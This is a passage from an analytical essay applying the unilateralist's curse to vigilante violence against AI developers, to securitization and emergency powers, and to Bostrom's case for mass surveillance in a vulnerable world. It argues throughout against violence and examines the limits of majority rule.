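The normal distribution may also underestimate how often people make extreme errors, because illness or despair can badly distort a person's judgement. If one person in 10,000 would favour an attack however harmful it was, an audience of 10,000 would include at least one such person about 63% of the time. A norm of reconsidering one's estimates is unlikely to restrain that person.

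However, the model assumes that everyone who favours an attack carries it out, while real people are also held back by fear, conscience and revulsion. If a million people had considered attacking AI developers and 0.135% had gone ahead, there would have been about 1,350 attackers. The number so far is tiny by comparison, even though warnings about AI have reached a very large audience. The calculation shows why a group can't rely on its members' good judgement alone, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will happen.

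### Should people stop giving the warning?

Some critics think advocates should be much more careful about what they say because of the size of their audience. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the protest groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism against technology, replied that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that raise concerns. He noted that the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after people ignored their complaints.

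The calculation doesn't settle this dispute, because a larger audience makes it more likely that someone will draw a violent conclusion, but also that someone will find a lawful way to reduce the danger. If the danger is real, silence could do far more harm than the attacks it prevented would have. Yudkowsky argues more generally that society shouldn't let the possible reaction of one disturbed person decide what everyone else may discuss.

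Advocates can still choose their words with that person in mind. Mowshowitz thinks they should feel free to say that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, if they believe it, but should stop calling developers murderers. The argument for force has two premises, that there is a deadly threat and that particular people have made themselves legitimate targets. Advocates can warn about AI by asserting only the first premise, but calling developers murderers supplies the second.

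### What the calculation can tell one person

The 74% figure applies to the group, so it doesn't show that any particular person has made a mistake. Nearly all of the 1,000 people judge the attack correctly, and each could truthfully say that his own chance of such a large error was tiny.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one proposed attack in a hundred would be worth +3 and the rest −3. Someone this reliable who considers only his own favourable estimate should conclude that the attack has an 88% chance of being one of the good ones, because an error large enough to make a bad attack look good is even rarer than a good attack.

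But if the attack were good, almost every other competent person who considered it would agree with him. One independent rejection cancels out his own estimate and returns the chance that the attack is good to 1%. A second reduces it to about one in 73,000. The evidence against him is therefore other people's opinions of the attack, and even allowing for shared errors, he would need to explain away a great many objections.

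The calculation is more useful for choosing a rule for everyone. A rule that allowed people to attack whenever they felt certain would also allow attacks by people who were wrong, since they can feel just as certain as people who are right. A general rule against violence on one's own judgement would prevent those mistaken attacks, which can kill someone and discredit a movement. It would also prevent any worthwhile attack, but one person can't stop AI development alone, and if Yudkowsky is right about how easily companies replace people, almost nothing would be lost.

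### Cowards, believers and deadlines

A determined person can accept all this and still exempt himself, for example by dismissing everyone else's restraint as cowardice. Critics of the warnings have encouraged this. One anonymous account that Mowshowitz quotes called advocates weak for refusing to do what their beliefs supposedly demanded.

Frightened people's silence is poor evidence of what they think, but the leading advocates have argued publicly and at length that violence would make things worse. Fear of acting doesn't explain why they would need to invent such detailed reasons. Some have also tried to prevent violence, which is hard to reconcile with secretly approving of it. One advocate of action against AI risk, who wrote the essay *You can't trust violence*, personally warned AI companies' security teams about Kirchner after he disappeared.

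Yudkowsky adds that people who taunt advocates to commit violence must expect the violence to help their own side, since otherwise they would fear it. This argument is weaker, because someone who posts a taunt online may not have thought about its effects. But it does give a would-be attacker a reason to ask who would benefit from his attack.

The vigilante might instead count only people who share his belief in the danger, arguing that doubters haven't understood it and that their opinion of the attack is therefore worthless. But their doubts are still evidence about whether the danger is as great as he thinks, and he can't ignore that evidence merely because it is unfavourable. Most believers would oppose the attack too, including Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic about AI as anyone. Mowshowitz reports that the vast majority of prominent people who fear extinction have consistently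 condemned violence outside the law. To find a group that agreed with him, the vigilante would have to exclude these people as well and keep only supporters of the attack, so their agreement would result from how he had chosen them.

He may instead accept that he could be wrong but insist that there is no time to find out. Weaker evidence can justify acting when failing to act would do more harm than acting mistakenly, as in the example of the three developers considering a pivotal act. But in that example, a good act would remove the danger. If an attack would leave the danger almost unchanged, holding back does almost no harm, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Yudkowsky compares this to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Being more certain of the diagnosis wouldn't make a cruel and useless act any more likely to cure the child.

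In its most extreme form, the argument about time is that if doom is certain, anything with some chance of success is worth trying. But if extinction is certain whatever anyone does, the attack is futile too. If the attack could help, so could other efforts, such as a treaty, and the attack might ruin them. Even if the attacker hopes only to buy time, a few weeks' delay at one company would be worth little if the attack set back an international agreement by years.

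### What the principle leaves out

These answers all concern whether the vigilante has misjudged the consequences. Even if the answers succeed, the principle of conformity is a strange rule to apply to killing. Following it makes people less likely to act alone, but most of us would want that likelihood to be zero. The principle can also permit violence that a group supports. If five people could carry out an attack and voted four to one in favour, they could satisfy the principle's majority rule without asking the victim. Widening the vote would help, but a person's life would still depend on what the majority thought of the consequences.

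We therefore need other grounds for restraint. These differ most when the vigilante is right. He may be right that AI threatens everyone but wrong that violence would help, or right about both.

The likely backlash is a good reason for restraint in the first case. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make public oversight and international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies might start treating employees who raise concerns as security threats. Some backlash began at once, with Silicon Valley figures accusing AI critics of inspiring the attack on Altman's home (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026).

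Research on protest moderately supports this prediction. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones, but *You can't trust violence* acknowledges that they studied movements for independence or a change of regime, which may not resemble a campaign about one technology. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed studies of protests was 80% confident that violent ones don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another commenter replied that successful movements tend to conceal their violence afterwards, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that it worked. An objection to violence that depends on such evidence would fail if an attack would do more good than harm.

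The moral prohibition on killing doesn't depend on a forecast of public opinion. Mowshowitz says that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Many people would allow an exception for defending others, as in the case of the gunman, but usually only if the threat is imminent, the force is necessary and likely to succeed, and the target is responsible for the threat. An attack on a replaceable executive fails at least the success condition, even if everything the attacker believes about AI is true. If the attack would succeed, an absolute prohibition would still forbid it, but one with an exception for defence might not.

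The rule of law gives a further reason for restraint, which is everyone else's safety. Yudkowsky argues that when a state works well, people can predict its use of force and avoid it by obeying known rules. Nobody can do that if any stranger may attack them on the basis of a private theory. This reason holds even if one attacker's theory is correct, because many others who would claim the same right have wrong theories.

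One commenter accepts the value of predictable force but denies that it always comes from the state. Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws it accused the king of breaking, and some modern governments use violence capriciously. This is a fair objection to a rule of always obeying the state, but it does much less to justify vigilantism in a country where people can campaign, sue, vote and protest. The vigilante may reply that none of these will work in time.

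Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's offices show that people can break the law on their own judgement and still leave a court to decide whether to excuse them. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that the activists planned to go to trial and argue that they had acted in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. A blockade is also reversible, unlike a killing, because a court can end it. PauseAI rejects even this kind of lawbreaking.

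Long before these events, Yudkowsky had offered a more personal reason for restraint. In his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", he argued that people evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they should break the rules for the good of the group, when doing so would really serve themselves. Feeling that an exception is justified is therefore weak evidence that it is. In "Ethical Injunctions", published the same month, he concluded that people should refuse to do certain things even when they seem right, because faulty reasoning is more likely than a true exception.

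This argument differs from the curse in two ways. First, it applies even if only one person in the world could act, and a vote wouldn't necessarily correct the error, because everyone shares the tendency that causes it. Second, it applies even to someone who is confident and correct, because a vigilante who was right about everything would feel as certain as one who was wrong, and would have the same reason not to act on that feeling. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a human being can't be in a position to know that killing one person will certainly save five, even though a philosopher can stipulate it.

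## Does the norm bind governments and majorities?

A vigilante acts against the judgement of almost everyone else, but a government that detains people without trial or monitors all its citizens may have the support of the legislature and most of the public. The risk of extinction could help it win that support, because almost any measure seems moderate compared with the end of humanity.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

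*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of how governments obtain such powers. It is the central work of the Copenhagen School. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that the three regarded calling something a security issue as a speech act, in which saying the words performs an action, as when a person makes a bet or names a ship.

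Securitization begins when someone, usually a leader or official, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or perhaps all of humanity. The speaker thereby claims the right to use extraordinary measures in response. According to E-International Relations, leaders can take the issue out of normal politics and break the usual procedures only after an audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim.

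Under the theory, a government can securitize a real pandemic as well as an invented conspiracy. But according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), members of the Copenhagen School worried that thinking in terms of security could lead to excessive and escalating responses outside legal and political limits. In the security dilemma, a classic example of such escalation, one state takes steps to protect itself, other states can't tell whether it is preparing to defend or attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe. Critch expected rival laboratories to react to a planned pivotal act in much the same way.

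### When everyone agrees

Securitization works by persuading other people, whereas the unilateralist's curse arises when one actor goes ahead despite their disagreement. The better a government is at persuading its audience, the less the principle of conformity restrains it. If all five members of a group favour and vote for an emergency measure, none of them is acting unilaterally. With that support, the principle gives no more reason to object to detaining an unpopular minority than to adopting a new building code.

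This gap follows from the model. Its remedies change who decides and how the group combines its members' opinions, but they don't limit what the group may decide to do. How drastic a measure is matters only because it affects the measure's value and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A group should therefore demand stronger evidence before taking a drastic step, but once it has that evidence, the curse gives it no further reason to refuse.

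A unanimous group can still be wrong, for example when fear leads everyone to the same mistake. This isn't the unilateralist's curse, since a frightened person deciding alone would probably make that mistake too.

### Governments that act alone

The principle does restrain a government that acts against the judgement of other governments. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that when scientists defer to national law, they leave the decision with whichever nation views the initiative most favourably. How much this deference helps depends on whether governments are better judges than scientists.

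Suppose that five scientists in each of twenty countries could start cooling the planet, that doing so would be worth −1, and that their errors in estimating that value are independent and follow the standard normal distribution.

| Who can act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| Any of the 100 scientists | almost 100% |
| Any of 20 governments, each as good a judge as one scientist | 96.8% |
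| Any of 20 governments, with errors half as large | 36.9% |
| All countries through one joint decision, with errors half as large | 2.3% |

Reducing the number of actors from a hundred to twenty barely helps. Halving each government's errors, perhaps by making it consult widely, helps much more, but a harmful programme would still go ahead more than a third of the time because twenty governments are deciding separately.

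A government may also act alone to prevent a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise a 2002 passage by Bostrom about technologies that could cause extinction. Bostrom argued that a country's decision to develop such a technology outside international control "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and that other countries could be justified in violating that country's sovereignty to stop it.

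The curse, which Bostrom helped to name after he wrote this, gives a reason for caution. If several countries could launch such an attack, and each relied on its own intelligence reports, the most alarmed country would decide for all of them. It might have found evidence that the others missed, or it might have mistaken a harmless laboratory for a threat. Under the principle, it should share its evidence and give weight to the others' refusal to attack. As with a pivotal act, though, this advice is weaker if waiting would allow the catastrophe to happen.

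### Governments with a veto

A single party can also block what others want, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Bostrom and colleagues note that in the Council's early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new countries out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. The same problem arises when every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, or when a committee can't meet unless all its members attend.

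Many vetoes in the UN Security Council serve national interests, and the principle doesn't cover those. But a permanent member that sincerely believes a resolution would do harm should consider that its veto matters only when the resolution would otherwise pass. If the resolution's supporters are also acting for the common good, their support is evidence that the member has underestimated the resolution's value. The member can comply with the principle by abstaining, since a permanent member's abstention doesn't block a resolution.

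The calculation mirrors the one for the best action threshold. Under the same assumptions, each of five members should use its veto only if it estimates the resolution's value to be below −1.13. Far fewer good resolutions would then fail, but a few more harmful ones would pass.

The spoiler half of the principle therefore counts against demanding unanimity in general. This is uncomfortable in the case of emergency measures, because if four of the five members want to authorise a war or a worldwide system of surveillance, the principle gives the fifth a reason to stand aside. It also provides no objection to an extreme measure that everyone supports.

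The objector can answer that, as with a pivotal act, unanimity may be the best rule when wrongly acting is much worse than wrongly holding back. That could easily be so if the measure led to war or a permanent loss of liberty. But if the measure might prevent extinction, its supporters can say that wrongly refusing it would be even worse. The dispute then depends on how likely extinction is without the measure, and the curse gives no way to estimate that.

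The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Requiring unanimity on emergency powers protects people from the government only if the powers end by default. If they expire after six months unless every party votes to renew them, one objector can end them. If they last until every party votes to end them, one supporter can keep them in force indefinitely.

### Governments that people defer to

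Others may also defer to a government. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following existing laws may sometimes mean "deferring to biased procedures or agents". An emergency law that lets a president decide lifts the curse, just as letting the tallest person decide would. But the president may be a poor judge and, unlike the tallest person, gains power by declaring an emergency.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority the "Stomp Reflex". CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice of his BBC article, summarises his view that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp note that the United States passed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act allowed the government to detain migrants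 indefinitely without prosecution, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where executives used more of the emergency provisions meant to protect people, even allowing for the severity and size of the disaster. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) think it plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also find that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency.

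This last result is roughly what the curse would predict, since declaring an emergency is easier when fewer people have to approve it. But countries that make emergencies easy to declare may also protect rights poorly in other ways, which could explain the result instead. Disasters such as floods and earthquakes are also much smaller than anything that threatens extinction, so they are an uncertain guide to what governments would do under such a threat.

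Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Cremer and Kemp argue that fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear war, and to adopt a level of secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and cause seventy million deaths in twenty-five minutes. In their view, these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

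A government's response to an existential threat can give individuals the ability to take an irreversible step alone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for a significant part of the Cold War, the authority to launch nuclear weapons was delegated several levels down the American chain of command, further than the official rules suggest. Delegation makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. The curse is a good argument against such an emergency measure, even if everyone in government supports it, because the measure creates a unilateralist situation.

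### From restraint to policing

The curse can also seem to support emergency powers. If enough people can take a disastrous step, someone probably will, and a norm of restraint affects only those who accept it. The only safe policy may then seem to be making the step impossible for everyone.

Bostrom makes an argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

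In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

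In his main example, Bostrom supposes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and persuades the American government to ban research in nuclear physics. The secret gets out anyway, perhaps because an opponent of the ban decides that the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risks. In a note, Bostrom connects this possibility with the unilateralist's curse.

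The curse explains how well-meaning people might reveal the secret, but not who would use the bombs. Bostrom expects the users to be nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what would happen. They aren't misjudging the common good, so a principle for people who care about it wouldn't restrain them.

The arithmetic is similar, however. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. If the proportion were one in a million and ten million people had the means, the chance that at least one of them would do it would be 99.995%. Halving the proportion would reduce the chance only to 99.3%. Bostrom therefore doubts that changing people's motives would help much and turns to policing instead.

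In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI programs search the recordings for suspicious activity. Officers review anything the programs flag and can question the wearer or send the police.

He adds that governments might lock people up in advance if unreliable indicators suggested a greater than 1% chance that they would attempt to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If one person in a million is a plotter, the police would have to identify every plotter and wrongly imprison no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. In a population of eight billion, that would still put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

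### Who restrains the police?

Bostrom lists many of the dangers himself. Surveillance could help a despotic government survive or an intolerant majority impose its way of life, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In the forum discussion *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter complains that critics often misread him. The commenter says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a black ball that would let one malicious act cause a pandemic that kills billions.

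Bostrom's condition means that he is not calling for such a system now regardless of the risks, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. He argues that the danger might become visible only hours or days before it was too late, so the system might have to exist beforehand. A government would then have to decide whether to build it without knowing whether the condition was true. Bostrom suggests keeping the system on standby until needed, though he admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

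Building or switching on the system is itself an initiative that people can misjudge. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance, who feared the decision might pass to people with "a misguided confidence in their own ability to secretly judge the public good". If several agencies could each switch the system on, the most alarmed agency would decide for everyone. As a safeguard, Bostrom proposes designing the system to work only if several independent parties give permission. Like other requirements for multiple approvals, this would prevent many mistaken uses but could also prevent a necessary one.

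He mentions another possible safeguard in a note. When the AI flagged someone, a hundred randomly chosen citizens could watch the anonymous recording, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating. Suppose each citizen independently has a 5% chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 30% chance of suspecting a plotter. The panel would then report about 3% of the innocent people it reviewed and almost every plotter, while a single citizen would report 5% of the innocent people and miss 70% of the plotters.

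These figures are invented, but they show how readily an extreme measure can include the remedies for the curse. Pooling independent opinions makes the surveillance more accurate, and so perhaps easier to justify, but it doesn't show that a government is permitted to put a camera on everyone.

Bostrom does connect the powers he discusses with public agreement. He argues that the police need the ability to suppress only activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. That test is much stricter than a simple majority, but it applies to what the police are supposed to prevent, and they could use the equipment for other purposes. His argument would also allow one superpower to become strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He says this would "theoretically be satisfactory" as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, though that is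 not a recommendation.

It is still an odd result for an argument that draws on the unilateralist's curse. A superpower without rivals would escape the curse, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The principle of conformity helps most when several actors have similar power, and helps little once one has overpowered the rest.

A country might also refuse to watch its citizens because it values their privacy. Where a single attack could kill billions, Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that gives terrorists a safe haven. It would be a spoiler in the terms used here, and under the principle it should consider giving way. That makes sense if the country has underestimated the danger. But if it understands the danger and gives more weight to freedom, its refusal needn't be an error, and other countries would need a different argument for overriding it.

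Cremer and Kemp doubt that surveillance would work. They say there is little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also say that catastrophic hazards are created mainly by powerful states, large technology companies and the military industry, which often control the surveillance. Bostrom partly anticipates this second objection, accepting that policing individuals wouldn't stop states from attacking each other and might even make such attacks more likely, so he also calls for stronger global governance.

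They would rather stop developing some of the dangerous technologies. Their example is the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which they think successfully discouraged further research. The example shows that a ban doesn't always require governments to watch everyone, though weather modification is much easier to give up than an activity that promises enormous profits. A ban on something a person could do secretly at home would raise the question of policing again.

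### Why a field's consensus may be weak evidence

Cremer and Kemp's broader complaint is about who advises governments on existential risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", according to which a technologically advanced future would be enormously valuable and failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks so much is at stake could justify almost anything that improved the odds. They think an aspiring autocrat could easily borrow this reasoning, though they don't accuse most of the field of wanting such measures.

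Cremer and Kemp describe the field of existential risk as small and unusually uniform. When they wrote, most of it was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, a few very rich donors provided much of the money, and moral philosophers from one tradition dominated its highest levels. But its influence was growing, and existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that the dominant approach fits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

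People who have read the same books and depend on the same donors are likely to share errors. Suppose a hundred experts estimate the value of an emergency measure whose true value is −1, and half the variance in each expert's error comes from a common source. Their average will be about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. It will be wrongly positive about 8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the average of five independent estimates.

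If one such field advised twenty governments, the governments would share its errors too. A lone optimist among them would be less likely, so the curse would be weaker. But when the advice was wrong, many of them would adopt the same harmful measure, and each could cite the others' agreement as evidence that it was right.

Pressure to agree can weaken a consensus further. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about publishing the paper, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some of the disagreement was about whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and they did publish the paper, even though Cremer worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom. But if other researchers had similar worries and kept quiet, the field would look more united than it was.

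Cremer and Kemp discuss both shared errors and unusual values, which are different. They acknowledge that a view can be unrepresentative without being wrong. A panel of experts from every country might correct a factual mistake about how well surveillance works, but it couldn't show merely by outnumbering the original experts that they were wrong to care so much about distant future generations.

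Experiments and surveys could test whether warnings about extinction make people more willing to accept emergency powers, but Cremer and Kemp rely mainly on examples from terrorism, natural disasters and nuclear weapons. Those examples make the danger credible but provide little evidence of its size. Concern about extinction could also lead a government to limit its own powers, for example by giving up weapons.

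### Would a vote of everyone affected help?

One reply in defense of the principle of conformity is that its critics have the wrong group of voters in mind. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether to count everyone an initiative affects, and worldwide surveillance would affect nearly everyone. If all these people judged it independently and then voted, they might well reject it. Agreement among a group of officials or experts would then not be enough to satisfy the principle.

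Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend that citizens' assemblies discuss policies for reducing existential risk, and that a wider pool of citizens approve them. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate extreme measures that would harm them. They cite surveys that found little public enthusiasm for using nuclear weapons, and evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

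The record is less encouraging right after an attack. An elected legislature passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom's prediction about imprisoning innocent people concerns public opinion. Securitization needs an audience's consent, so a vote by a frightened audience may only confirm that securitization has succeeded. Voting protects people if their opinions are independent, and opinions are least independent when everybody has just seen the same terrible event.

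A second vote may help with this. In the earlier example of a shared bias, five people overestimated a measure worth −1 by 1.5, and a majority approved it about 83% of the time. If their fear has faded by the time they vote on renewal, so that they overestimate the measure by only 0.5, a majority will approve it about 17% of the time. This is a good reason to make emergency powers expire unless a later vote renews them. The later vote helps only if people can still learn how the government has used those powers and the government hasn't silenced opponents of renewal.

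Little of this depends on the unilateralist's curse. When a national government is considering emergency powers at home, it may be the only body that could impose them, in which case the curse provides no reason for a vote. Condorcet's theorem may provide a reason, because many independent judges tend to be more accurate than a single judge. The two arguments rest on the same mathematics, but Condorcet's would apply even when only one government could act, and would favour a vote even if that government were too cautious.

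Cremer and Kemp also appeal to people's right to a say when they write that choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour. That right doesn't depend on how accurate anyone's judgement is, so it would apply even to a wise government, whether it acted alone or with other wise governments.

Neither kind of argument for voting fully protects the people who lose. A well-informed majority could vote to detain innocent people because it correctly expected to be safer as a result, even if the detainees had taken part in the discussion and the vote. A right not to be imprisoned without trial would protect them, provided that the majority couldn't suspend it by declaring an emergency. Such a right limits what a government may do, however many people agree.
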